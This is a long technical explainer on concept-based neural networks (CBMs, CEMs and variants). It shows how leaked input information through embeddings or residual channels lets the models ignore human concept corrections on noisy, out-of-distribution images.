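# Why concept-based models may ignore human corrections on out-of-distribution inputs

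## What is a concept-based model, and what does correcting it involve?

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts a label in two steps. It first predicts a set of concepts, which are properties of the input that a person can understand, such as "has stripes" or "has a red breast". It then uses those concepts to predict the label, such as the species of a bird. Researchers build models this way so that a person can read the predicted concepts, replace any wrong values with the right ones, and have the model predict the label again. Such a replacement is a correction (the technical literature mostly calls it an intervention). *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) and *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) report that in several leading designs, corrections lose much of their effect when the input differs from the model's training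 data.

### From a photograph to a label

A model given a photograph of a red-breasted parrot, an example from De Santis and colleagues, might predict "no" for the concept "red breast" and, partly for that reason, name the wrong bird. A person who sees the red breast can change the entry to "yes". The model then recomputes the label, which may now be "red-breasted parrot". The person can make this correction without knowing the species.

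The standard design for this is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues brought into current use in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A concept encoder, g, takes the input x (here the pixels) and returns k numbers, one per concept. A label predictor, f, takes those k numbers and returns a label. The full model is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the label only through the k concept values, which form the bottleneck. For example, a common bird model reduces the 268,203 numbers in a 299 by 299 pixel colour photograph to 112 concept values.

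Suppose g gives "red breast" 0.1, "green wings" 0.9 and "hooked bill" 0.8, and f is a weighted sum, as it often is in practice. The weights for "red-breasted parrot" are 4, 1 and 2, so its score is 2.9. The weights for "green parrot" are 0, 2 and 2, so its score is 3.4, and the model predicts "green parrot". Changing "red breast" from 0.1 to 1 raises the first score to 6.5 and leaves the second at 3.4, so the prediction changes to "red-breasted parrot".

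### Three ways to train the two parts

Training needs examples that carry both concept labels and a final label. At test time the model needs only the input. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures:

- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts from the input, and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. The two parts meet only at test time.
- Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on the concept values that g actually outputs, mistakes included.
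- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A very large λ approaches sequential training. As λ falls towards zero, the model turns into an ordinary network that ignores the concepts.

On bird photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of test images, the independent model 24.0%, and the sequential model 24.3%. An ordinary network of the same kind, trained without concepts, misclassified 17.5%. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, all three concept-based versions had a slightly lower average error than the ordinary network.

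The choice of procedure also affects what a correction does. An independent f is trained only on true concept values, which are what a person supplies when correcting the model. A sequential or joint f is trained on the outputs of g, which have a different distribution, so true values differ slightly from the inputs it was trained on. The X-ray results are consistent with this. The independent model did a little worse than the others with no corrections, but better than both once the experimenters had replaced all ten concepts with their true values. One joint model, with λ set at 0.01, got slightly worse when given the true concepts. So even on familiar data, a correct concept value helps only to the extent that f has learned to use it.

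### Carrying out a correction

If g outputs probabilities, a person corrects a concept by setting its value to 1 if the concept is present and to 0 if it is absent. The other concepts stay the same, and f runs again. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) point out in *Concept Embedding Models* that people can use the same edit to ask what-if questions. For example, if someone changes the size of a black bird with a black beak from "medium" to "large", a model may switch its prediction from crow to raven.

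Many models, however, pass f an unbounded score instead of a probability, because such models are easier to train. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns a score s into a probability, so a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 4 means about 98%. A person who answers "yes" means 100%, which would require an infinite score, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) note in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Koh and colleagues instead replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of the concept's scores on the training data, and a "no" with the 5th.

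This is a workaround, as its inventors acknowledged. If only one training image in twenty shows a concept, the 95th percentile falls roughly at the boundary between images with the concept and images without it, so a firm "yes" may enter the model as a weak one. As an alternative, Koh and colleagues trained a joint bird model whose f reads probabilities. Its error before any correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

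Experimenters usually correct related concepts as a group, because a person who reports the wing colour settles "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept at once. In most experiments a program, rather than a person, makes the corrections by looking up the true concept values in the dataset and inserting them. On the knee X-rays, inserting two of the ten values this way cut the model's typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a four-step severity scale.

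*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people correct the right concepts, using 705 participants across two studies. In one study, people told two sparrow species apart with help from a model that displayed six concepts. Those who could edit the concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They named the species correctly on 88% of the trials in which they changed something and on 79% of the others, though keener participants may account for part of that gap. In the other study, on fraudulent emails, the concepts were vaguer ("time pressure", for instance) and editing them made no significant difference. In each study, about a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. People can evidently find some of a model's concept errors when the concepts are easy to see, but they miss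 many.

### When the concepts do not settle the label

A concept set is incomplete when it lacks some of the information needed to predict the label. For example, two species may share every listed concept and differ only in leg colour. A CBM can then only guess between them, however accurate its concepts are, while an ordinary network can use leg colour. Formally, p(y | c) differs from p(y | c, x), meaning that the label y still depends on the input x once all the concepts c are known. Almudévar and colleagues describe incomplete concept sets as typical of real-world data. This is unsurprising, since somebody has to choose the concepts and pay for the labelling.

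A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can be much less accurate when it uses fewer concepts. In 2025 experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a plain CBM correctly identified 71.0% of test photographs of birds with 112 concepts but only 56.5% with 22, while an ordinary network stayed at about 71%. On animal photographs, cutting the number of concepts from 85 to 9 lowered the CBM's accuracy from 87.5% to 76.3%, while the ordinary network stayed at 89%.

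That gap is the reason for the richer designs. Koh and colleagues had already considered giving the model a side channel straight from the input to the label, but they saw that the channel might carry information about the very concept a person was trying to correct. Two years later, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector computed partly from the input instead of by a single number. In the 2025 comparison, a CEM with the 22 bird concepts reached 74.4%, which more than closed the gap.

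### The main datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets, two of which also have a deliberately incomplete version. The figures are from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues.

| Dataset | Labels | Concepts | Concept groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 200 species | 112 | 28 |
| CUB-Incomplete | 200 species | 22 | 7 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 species | 85 | 28 |
| AwA2-Incomplete | 50 species | 9 | 6 |
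| CelebA (faces) | 256 classes | 6 | none |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 10 classes | 143 | none |

For the incomplete versions, the experimenters randomly chose which concepts to keep. CUB-Incomplete keeps concept groups including breast colour and bill shape. AwA2-Incomplete keeps nine single concepts, including "stripes", "flippers", "fierce" and "solitary".

CelebA's concept set is incomplete by construction. Each class is a combination of eight yes-or-no facial attributes, which gives 256 possible classes, but only 230 appear in the training images. The model receives six of the eight attributes as concepts, so each setting of those six leaves four possible classes.

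The concept labels for CIFAR-10 come from software rather than people, so the "true" concept values are sometimes wrong. An automated procedure supplied 143 short descriptions to serve as concepts, and a vision-language model called CLIP scored how well each image matched each description. The experimenters then counted each concept as present in the half of the images that scored highest for it.

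A subtler problem with CUB is that a simulated correction sometimes inserts a value that a person looking at the photograph would not have given. The original labels came from crowdworkers, one per image, who recorded 312 attributes. Because these labels were noisy, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of a species the same concept values, and dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112. A bird photographed from behind can therefore carry the label "striped breast". In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels match what the annotator recorded for the individual image about 82% of the time, and only about 84% of the time for annotations that the crowdworkers had marked as certain. The crowdworkers' own errors explain some of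 the mismatch.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A model learns from examples drawn from some distribution, such as photographs taken by certain cameras, in certain places, at a certain quality. Test inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution. A distribution shift is a change in the distribution between training and use, and inputs from the new distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). The shift may be as mild as blur or a lower resolution. Koh and colleagues tested a harsher shift by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network, which had relied on the backgrounds, misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, while the joint CBM misclassified 48.2%. In 2020, a concept bottleneck therefore seemed to offer modest protection against distribution shift, though the same researchers warned that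 this would depend on the concepts and on the shift.

In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues most often shifted images with a kind of "salt and pepper" noise, which sets up to a tenth of an image's colour values to their maximum or to zero. On CUB, this noise lowered a plain CBM's accuracy from 71% to 14% before any correction. They argue that corrections should matter most in such conditions, and give the example of a noisy X-ray that an expert can still read. They ran no experiment on X-rays, but the reasoning is plausible. The encoder g was trained on clean images, and nothing in its training determined what it should output on speckled ones. A radiologist can still see the outline of a bone spur through scattered dots. If the noise is so heavy that the expert cannot make out the concept either, the expert cannot supply a correction.

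A corrected concept is right by definition, according to the dataset's labels. In a plain CBM, as De Santis and colleagues stress, it also no longer depends on the input, because the person's value replaces g's output. If a person corrects all 112 bird concepts, f receives the same 112 numbers whether the photograph is clean or speckled. The predicted label may still be wrong, since the concept set may be incomplete or f may predict poorly even from true concept values, but it will be the same for both photographs.

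CEMs behave differently. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CEMs labelled noisy images much less accurately than clean ones, even after the experimenters had corrected every concept. Since the concepts were right in both cases, the difference in accuracy must have another cause.

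## How much of the input remains in the representation after a correction?

Suppose a person corrects every concept in a clean and a speckled photograph of the same bird, and the model still gives the two photographs different labels. The bottlenecks must then still differ, because the label predictor f receives nothing else. Whether they can differ after a full correction depends on the architecture, and can be determined from each architecture's formula for a correction.

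Almudévar and colleagues use the conditional mutual information I(Z; X | C) to measure how much information the bottleneck Z contains about the input X beyond what the concepts C provide. It is zero if inputs with the same concepts always produce the same bottleneck. They apply it to uncorrected models, one concept at a time, but it works equally well for measuring how much of the input remains in a corrected bottleneck.

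### One formula for CBMs and CEMs

Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, write corrections to CBMs and CEMs as a single formula. Each concept i has one representation for "present", c_i+, and one for "absent", c_i−. The model mixes them according to the predicted probability p_i:

ĉ_i = p_i c_i+ + (1 − p_i) c_i−

A correction replaces p_i with 1 or 0, so the mixture becomes c_i+ or c_i− alone.

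In a CBM that passes probabilities, c_i+ is 1 and c_i− is 0, so the mixture equals p_i. A correction replaces p_i with a constant, so I(Z; X | C) is zero once a person has corrected every concept.

A partial correction leaves some of the input in the representation. If someone corrects five of the seven concept groups in CUB-Incomplete, g still computes the values in the other two from the photograph. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that an ordinary CBM treats the concepts as independent given the image, so correcting one concept leaves the predictions for the rest unchanged. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a variant that models the dependencies between concepts, so that a correction to one can update the others, but the updated predictions still start from the photograph.

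In a CEM, the network computes c_i+ and c_i− from the input, and that changes the answer.

### What a correction does in a CEM

A CEM builds its bottleneck in four steps:

1. A large image network, the backbone, turns the photograph x into a list of numbers.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn that list into two vectors, c_i+(x) and c_i−(x). Each has m entries, and m was 16 in most of the 2025 experiments.
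3. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both vectors and returns the probability p_i.
4. The model mixes the two vectors by the formula above and joins the k mixtures end to end.

With 112 concepts and 16 entries each, f receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

If we write the dependence on the input into the formula, it becomes

ĉ_i = p_i c_i+(x) + (1 − p_i) c_i−(x)

Suppose the model gives "red breast" a probability p_i of 0.1. The mixture is then 0.1 c_i+(x) + 0.9 c_i−(x). A person who sees the red breast sets p_i to 1, which leaves c_i+(x). The correction removes the mistaken probability, but the remaining vector still depends on the photograph.

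For example, if m = 2 and two red-breasted birds differ only in leg colour, which is not among the concepts, the network might compute c_i+ = (3, 1) for the bird with grey legs and (3, 2) for the one with yellow legs. After a person answers "yes" for both, f can still distinguish the species by the second entry. A person who corrects all k concepts in a CEM chooses between two vectors for each concept, but the network computes those vectors from the photograph and the person cannot change them.

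Researchers use "leakage" to mean information about the input that reaches the label predictor without being part of the concept values. A bypass is a part of the architecture that lets leakage through.

In 2022, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues plotted these vectors for the concept "has white wings" and found separate clusters for birds with and without white wings. Each cluster contained smaller ones, and a vector's nearest neighbours mostly came from the same type of bird. So a vector that indicates white wings also holds a good deal of information about the species. In another test, they trained a CEM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then fitted a simple linear classifier to its bottleneck. The classifier predicted the other 84 concepts with 94.3% accuracy. This somewhat overstates how much the bottleneck holds, because most of the concepts are absent from most birds, so a classifier that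 always answered "absent" would also score well.

They also inserted deliberately wrong corrections. CEMs tolerated a few of these better than CBMs did, and the researchers suggested that even the wrong vector carries information about the label. This fits the formula, because if someone wrongly answers "no red breast" for a red-breasted parrot, f receives c_i−(x), which the network still computed from a picture of that parrot.

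CEMs were meant to retain information about the input. The paper that introduced them reports estimates of how much of this information the bottleneck held as training went on. The amount kept rising in CEMs, while CBMs with one number per concept tended to discard input information. The paper treats this difference as an advantage of CEMs because it explains how they can stay accurate with an incomplete concept set, and it is an advantage on photographs similar to the training data.

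### Training with corrections: RandInt and IntCEM

A plain CEM receives no corrections during training, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added a training routine called RandInt. At each training step, RandInt gives each concept an independent 0.25 probability of having its predicted p_i replaced with the true value. With 112 concepts, it replaces 28 on average. It would replace all 112 about once in 10^67 steps, so f almost never trains on a fully corrected bottleneck. But a confident and correct prediction already yields nearly the same vector as a correction, which narrows the difference between training and full correction.

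RandInt also changes what the two vectors learn. When it sets p_i to 1 for a bird with a red breast, c_i−(x) has a weight of zero, so the label error adjusts only c_i+(x), the vector for "present". That vector therefore learns from the labels of birds that have the concept. CEMs trained with RandInt gained clearly more from corrections than CEMs trained without it, though raising the probability much beyond 0.25 helped little more. RandInt did not help the other designs in the comparison. It also does not remove the input from c_i+(x). If anything, it trains the vector that a correction will select to carry more information useful for the label.

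The intervention-aware concept embedding model (IntCEM), the subject of *Learning to Receive Help*, takes the idea further. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw two weaknesses in RandInt. It penalises a wrong label equally whether the model has received one correction or fifty, and it treats every concept as equally likely to be corrected. During training, an IntCEM instead makes a series of T corrections and compares the label error before and after them:

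label loss = [loss before + γ^T × loss after] / (1 + γ^T)

The constant γ is greater than 1, so errors count more after a long series of corrections. With γ at 1.5 and six corrections, settings from the 2025 experiments, an error after the series counts about eleven times as much as one before it.

Another component, called a policy, chooses which concepts to correct. It learns by imitating a procedure that has access to the true label and always picks the concept whose correction would most raise the probability of that label. At test time, the policy can suggest to a person which concept to check next.

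Apart from those suggestions, a trained IntCEM works almost the same way as a CEM. The mixing formula is the same, and setting p_i to 1 still leaves c_i+(x), which depends on the input. The heavier penalty may lead the model to rely more on the person's choices and less on the other contents of the vectors. But the architecture doesn't guarantee this, and all corrections during training are made on in-distribution images.

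### Channels that a correction does not touch

Some designs keep one number per concept and carry extra information separately. The simplest is the hybrid CBM, a 2021 design that adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck. During training, these units can learn to encode anything that helps predict the label. A person can set "red breast" to 1 but cannot correct an unlabelled unit, because nobody knows what its right value would be.

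In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' 2025 comparison, the hybrid CBM had 50 unlabelled units on most datasets and 200 on CelebA, where there are only six concepts. After a person has corrected all six, 200 of the 206 numbers that f receives are still computed from the photograph.

In the 2022 experiments, hybrid CBMs were accurate before any correction, but right corrections barely improved their accuracy and wrong ones barely reduced it, even on clean images. Evidently f relied mostly on the unlabelled units. In a CEM, by contrast, each vector belongs to a concept, and a correction switches the whole vector.

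Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a network that somebody has already trained. For each concept they collect images that show it and images that do not, and they find the boundary that best separates the network's internal activations for the two sets. The direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's vector, v_i. If h(x) stands for the network's activations on input x, the concept value is the projection of h(x) onto v_i:

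value_i = ⟨h(x), v_i⟩ / ‖v_i‖²

A sparse linear predictor then turns these values into a label, using only some of the concepts for each class. The method does not need concept labels on the original training data, and the concept vectors can come from text descriptions.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues focused less on correcting single images than on letting people edit the predictor for all images at once. The 2025 experiments therefore needed a way to correct a post-hoc CBM, and used the 95th and 5th percentiles, as Koh and colleagues had for CBMs that pass unbounded scores. Label-free CBMs need a similar workaround because their concept scores come from a vision-language model and are never yes-or-no values. The two percentiles are the same for every photograph, so once a person has corrected every concept in a plain post-hoc CBM, nothing of the input remains in the representation.

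The version with a residual channel is another matter. It adds a term that reads the network's activations directly:

label scores = f(concept values) + r(h(x))

Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit r last, with everything else fixed, so that it supplies what the concepts lack. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, so it must have changed the predicted label of at least 16% of the images. They report that on ordinary test data r mostly changed predictions where the concept-based prediction was wrong, but they warn that it may dominate the prediction when the concepts are insufficient. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the channel slightly differently, as raw activations placed next to the concept values, but with a linear predictor this gives the same kind of sum.

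The residual can cancel a correction because the model adds the two terms. In the parrot example from the previous section, changing "red breast" to 1 raised the score for "red-breasted parrot" from 2.9 to 6.5, which beat the 3.4 for "green parrot". Suppose that r adds 4 to "green parrot" and nothing to the other class. After the correction, the total is 6.5 for "red-breasted parrot" and 7.4 for "green parrot", so the label stays wrong. The correction had its full effect on the concept term but did not change r. Deleting r from a trained model also removes the accuracy it contributed.

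### Vectors that a correction makes constant

The vector-based designs discussed so far keep the input after a correction, but the probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM) is an exception. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed it for images in which it is unclear whether a concept is present. For each concept, the network predicts a normal distribution over vectors instead of a single vector, and the spread of the distribution shows how uncertain the concept is. The model samples vectors from this distribution (50 in the 2025 experiments) and passes them on, and a final layer compares the result with a learned vector for each class.

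Before any correction, this representation depends on the photograph, just as a CEM's does. Corrections work differently because ProbCBM learns an average vector for "concept present" and another for "concept absent", and these vectors, called global embeddings, are the same for every input. When a person answers "yes", the model replaces the vectors it sampled for this photograph with the global embedding for "present". Once every concept has been corrected, f receives only global embeddings, so I(Z; X | C) is zero, as in a plain CBM.

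A CEM could not use this step without retraining, because it computes its vectors from each image and has no stored vector to swap in.

*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, however, argues that models with normally distributed embeddings should respond to corrections no differently from CEMs, because they do not capture how the concepts depend on one another. This is a fair point about how far one correction can improve the predictions for other concepts, but it does not address what the correction puts into the bottleneck, which differs between the two designs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues list ProbCBM among the models with a bypass in one passage and among the models with global embeddings in another. The first description fits ProbCBM before a correction, and the second fits it afterward.

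How much of the input remains therefore depends on whether everything f receives after the corrections is determined only by the person's answers, not on whether the model represents a concept by a number or by a vector. A full set of corrections removes the input from ProbCBM's representation even though it uses vectors, while most of the single numbers in the hybrid CBM may stay unchanged.

Keeping the corrected representation constant across inputs hurts performance when the concept set is incomplete. ProbCBM and plain CBMs both perform worse than CEMs on the incomplete datasets. The two remedies proposed in 2025, MixCEM and V-CEM, both try to combine a global embedding with information from the input.

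### The same argument in terms of probabilities

De Santis and colleagues reach the same distinction by drawing each model as a graph, with arrows that show which quantity the model computes from which. In a CBM, one arrow runs from the input x to the concepts c, and another runs from c to the label y. The model's prediction is a product of two factors:

p(y, c | x) = p(y | c) p(c | x)

A correction sets c by hand, so p(c | x) drops out. What remains is p(y | c), in which x does not appear.

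A CEM has one more quantity, the embeddings, written e here. Arrows run into e from both c and x, so the model needs the distribution p(e | c, x), and it predicts the label from e. A correction again removes p(c | x), but it leaves

∫ p(y | e) p(e | c, x) de

and x is still there. The person has cut the arrow from the input to the concepts, while the one from the input to the embeddings is intact.

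De Santis and colleagues separate two operations that are both called intervention. In a concept correction, the person replaces the value c_i, and the model recomputes the embedding from that value and from x. In an embedding correction, the person's answer replaces the embedding itself. ProbCBM uses embedding corrections, which turn p(e | c, x) into a fixed vector for each value of c. The scheme also covers hybrid CBMs and post-hoc CBMs with a residual, in which an arrow runs from x to y without passing through the concepts.

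These graphs describe the flow of computation inside a model, not birds themselves. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues caution that a concept intervention differs from an intervention in a causal model.

### Ordinary concept values also carry extra information

The graph for the CBM is simplified in that it treats the numbers that reach f as the concepts themselves. Almudévar and colleagues object to this in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Training requires each unit to predict its concept but does not stop it from encoding other information. In statistical terms, the unit is sufficient for its concept without being minimal.

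A single number can carry extra information about the input because the training target doesn't fix its exact value. Suppose a CBM passes scores to f, and g gives "red breast" a score of 3 for birds with grey legs and 5 for birds with yellow legs. These scores correspond to probabilities of 95% and 99%, so both count as a confident "yes", but f can still read the leg colour from the difference. Probabilities can also carry this information, though less easily, because 0.95 and 0.99 are close together.

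In the clearest demonstration, models had to name the shape of an object in generated images from the MPI3D dataset. The concepts included the object's colour and size, but its position along a horizontal axis had no concept label. The experimenters kept only combinations in which the concepts and the horizontal position together determined the shape. Every model predicted the concepts perfectly, but models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to f named the shape correctly about 24% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the ordinary CBM. The ordinary CBM must therefore have used information that was not in the concepts.

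Almudévar and colleagues measured the surplus by training two small networks to predict an unlabelled property, one from the true concepts alone and the other from those concepts and the bottleneck together. The surplus is the second network's improvement over the first. The table gives it as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the property, averaged over properties that help to predict the label.

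| Model | MPI3D | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 35.0 | 45.5 | 19.8 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| CBM | 28.1 | 18.1 | 18.5 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| CEM | 43.2 | 15.8 | 27.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

On Shapes3D, another dataset of generated images, the CBM often holds less surplus than an ordinary network, and the CEM does not consistently hold more than the CBM. On the bird and animal photographs, the figures for all three models are within the margin of error of one another. These figures may be low partly because of the labels. Every bird of a species has the same concept values, so a dozen groups of concepts may already determine most of the remaining attributes, in which case the bottleneck can add little.

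Some of the extra information is irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, an object's orientation did not affect the label, but knowing the CBM's bottleneck representation reduced uncertainty about orientation by 20.6%, and knowing the CEM's reduced it by 40.9%.

All these measurements come from models before any correction, when a CBM and a CEM can be much alike. A correction affects them differently. Suppose the 95th percentile of a CBM's "red breast" scores is 4.6. A "yes" then replaces both the 3 and the 5 with 4.6, so that unit no longer contains the leg colour. Overwriting a whole unit with any constant, whether 1, 0 or a percentile, removes the extra information in it. In a CEM, a correction changes only the weights of the mixture, so the contents of the chosen vector stay.

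However, a correction removes surplus only from its own unit. The score for "green wings" may still hold traces of leg colour, or of the breast colour that the person has just corrected. If f receives scores or probabilities, it therefore keeps receiving surplus until the person has corrected every concept. A hard CBM avoids this problem by rounding each prediction to yes or no before passing it to f. In the MPI3D test, the units of one hard CBM held as much surplus as the CBM's, at 28.2%, but the rounding kept it from reaching f.

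Removing the surplus can also do harm. If f has learned to infer leg colour from the difference between 3 and 5, a constant 4.6 is misleading for a bird with grey legs. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could increase a CBM's error, which they attribute to leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that CBMs that pass scores became less accurate with more corrections when the concept set was incomplete. These CBMs fail because the correction deletes information that f depended on. Corrections can also fail to help in a CEM, but there the reason is that they delete too little.

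### What stays in each architecture

The table assumes that a person has corrected every labelled concept.

| Architecture | What a correction changes | What still depends on the input |
|---|---|---|
| CBM with probabilities | The concept's value becomes 1 or 0 | Nothing |
| CBM with scores | The score becomes the 95th or 5th percentile of the training scores | Nothing |
| Hard CBM | The yes-or-no value becomes the right one | Nothing |
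| ProbCBM | A global embedding replaces the sampled vectors | Nothing |
| Post-hoc CBM | The projection becomes the 95th or 5th percentile of the training values | Nothing |
| Post-hoc CBM with residual | The projection, as in the plain version | The residual term r(h(x)) |
| Hybrid CBM | The values of the labelled units | All the unlabelled units |
| CEM | The mixing weight p_i becomes 1 or 0 | The chosen vector, c_i+(x) or c_i−(x), for every concept |
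| IntCEM | The mixing weight, as in a CEM | The chosen vector for every concept |

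## Why does the remaining information block corrections on unfamiliar data?

A corrected CEM still depends on the photograph, but this hurts its accuracy only when the photograph is noisy. In 2025 tests by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, with all 22 CUB-Incomplete concepts corrected, a CEM named the right species for 92.1% of clean test images, compared with 79.6% for a plain CBM. On noisy versions of those images, the CBM stayed at 79.6%, while the CEM fell to 44.6%. So the information that helps a corrected CEM on familiar images must become harmful on unfamiliar ones.

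### How researchers discovered leakage

Researchers first worried about leakage because it cast doubt on whether people could trust a model's explanations. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the concept values in a CBM held more information than the concepts themselves. They attributed this to joint training, which lets the label error shape the concept encoder, and suggested training the encoder without the labels. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained that way.

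Their test used pictures of handwritten digits, with every 4 and 5 removed. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The right answer to both was "no" for every picture, so a predictor that used the true concept values could only guess and would be right half the time. The researchers trained the concept encoder first, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on the two probabilities it produced. That predictor was right 69% of the time.

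A concept probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two digits that are clearly not 4s can lie at different distances from that boundary, and the distance varies with other properties of the image. In this case, the "is a 4" output had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and an image's position along that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, a 2022 paper, describes the encoder as projecting each image onto a few directions, which preserves some of the structure of the data.

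Missing concepts make the problem worse. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only two of the numbers. A predictor given those two true concepts scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, so its two units must also have carried information about the third number. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the missing information did not reliably end up in that unit.

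Later papers define leakage in different ways. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as I(y; ĉ | c), the information that predicted concept probabilities give about the label beyond what the yes-or-no values give. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far the model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from the true concepts, but it exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed that limit. This exemption would hide the problem for corrections, because information that reaches f through a side channel can defeat a correction even if the designers added the channel on purpose.

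Researchers also knew that leakage could spoil corrections on familiar data. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compared two CBMs on generated images of coloured shapes. Both predicted every concept and label correctly, and differed only in how heavily training had penalised concept errors. When the experimenters replaced all six predicted concept values with the true ones, the model with the heavier penalty kept its perfect accuracy, while the other dropped to about 33%. The second model's label predictor relied on details of the predicted values that the corrections erased.

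Parisini and colleagues varied the weight on concept errors and the frequency of corrections when training CEMs. In every setting, the vectors for a single concept grouped by label as well as by concept. A heavier penalty on concept errors reduces leakage in a CBM, but in a CEM it moved the leaked information from the concept probabilities into the vectors, where a correction does not remove it.

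### From leakage to leakage poisoning

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the term "leakage poisoning" for what happens to such a model under distribution shift. On a familiar image, the bypass gives the label predictor f information that the concepts lack, such as leg colour, and f has learned in training how to use it. On an unfamiliar image, the network computes the bypass from pixels unlike those in its training data, so the bypass can take values that f never received in training. Correcting a concept leaves those values in place, so f combines the correct concept with a signal that no longer carries the same information as it did in training.

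De Santis and colleagues independently give nearly the same account. They write that a CEM's vectors may contain poor-quality information on unfamiliar inputs, which a person cannot override.

The remaining information blocks corrections only if the shift changes the bypass, f is sensitive to that change, and the change remains after the correction. The last condition is never met in a fully corrected plain CBM, but it is always met in a CEM. The damage in a CEM therefore depends on how far the shift moves the vectors and how much weight f gives to that movement.

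### What a correction does to the score

Nearly all the models in the 2025 comparison, including the CEM, use a single linear layer as the label predictor, so it is possible to work out exactly what a correction does. The score for a class is a constant b plus one term per concept:

score = b + Σ_i W_i · [p_i c_i+(x) + (1 − p_i) c_i−(x)]

Here W_i holds the weights that the class gives to the entries of concept i's vector, and the dot means that the model multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Correcting concept i to "present" sets p_i to 1, so term i becomes W_i · c_i+(x) and the other terms stay the same. Subtracting the old term from the new one gives the change in the score:

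change = (1 − p_i) W_i · (c_i+(x) − c_i−(x))

A correction to "absent" changes the score by −p_i W_i · (c_i+(x) − c_i−(x)). The model picks the class with the highest score, so its prediction depends on the gaps between class scores. The same formulas give the change in the gap between two classes if W_i is the difference between their weights.

In a CBM that passes probabilities, the correction changes the score by (1 − p_i)W_i, which was 3.6 in the earlier parrot example. The photograph affects how far the score has to move, but the concept's term ends up at W_i for any photograph.

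In a CEM, the photograph also determines the difference between the two vectors. Training with random corrections encourages a difference that f can use, but only on training images. On an unfamiliar image, the two vectors may be nearly alike, or differ mainly in entries to which W_i gives little weight. The correction then barely changes the score, whether the person says "yes" or "no". The difference could even change sign, so that an accurate correction would push the score the wrong way.

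A correction can also fail after moving the score by the full amount, as in the earlier example with a residual channel. Suppose a person has corrected every concept, and write c_i*(x) for the vector that each answer selects. Let a_i be the average of that vector over the training images with the same concept value. The score then splits into two parts:

score = [b + Σ_i W_i · a_i] + Σ_i W_i · (c_i*(x) − a_i)

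The part in square brackets depends only on the person's answers, like the score of a fully corrected CBM. The other sum, r(x), is everything the photograph still contributes. On familiar images, r(x) stays within a limited range and helps separate species that share the same concepts. Training does not limit r(x) in this way on unfamiliar images. If r(x) favours a wrong class strongly enough, it outweighs all the corrections combined.

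Small shifts can add up because r(x) sums over all the concepts. If noise lowered each of the 112 bird terms by 0.05, r(x) would fall by 5.6. Independent shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel, typically changing r(x) by only about 0.5. But shifts in a common direction are quite possible, since the network computes every vector from the same backbone output.

### An illustration with one concept

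The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and one concept, c. A positive score means class A. The correct label is A and the concept is present, but the model has predicted c = 0.

A CBM scores the image as 4c − 2. Before the correction, the score is −2, so the model answers B. Setting c to 1 gives a score of +2 for every photograph.

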